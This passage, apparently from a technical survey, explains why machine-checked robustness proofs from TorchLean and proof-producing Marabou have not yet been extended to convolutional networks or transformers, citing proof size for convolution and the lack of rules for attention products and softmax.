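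No published work reports that the checker in TorchLean or in the proof-producing version of Marabou accepted a robustness proof for a convolutional network or a transformer. The nearest result is for the wine classifier, which has 64 ReLUs, 32 leaky ReLUs (which return a small multiple of a negative input instead of 0) and 16 max-pooling units. Pooling is common in convolutional networks, but this classifier takes chemical measurements instead of images. TorchLean can run convolutional networks and language models, but George and colleagues present these examples as executable workflows, not as certified classifiers.

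Size is the main obstacle to handling convolution in Marabou's format. The Farkas test needs no new rule, because a convolution is linear, but a single layer with 16 filters on a 28 × 28 image has 12,544 ReLUs if it keeps the image's size. Each vector would then have more than 25,000 numbers. An average unminimised proof for the large digit classifier has about 50,000 vectors, and that many vectors of this length would fill 10 GB if stored in full. The search would probably also need more splits.

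Transformers need new rules as well. Their attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, then apply softmax, which uses the exponential function. Marabou's proof format covers only piecewise linear functions, so it can't express either step. TorchLean has interval rules for products, but its interval theorem doesn't cover softmax. So a checked proof for even a small vision transformer would require new theorems, no matter how much computing time was available.
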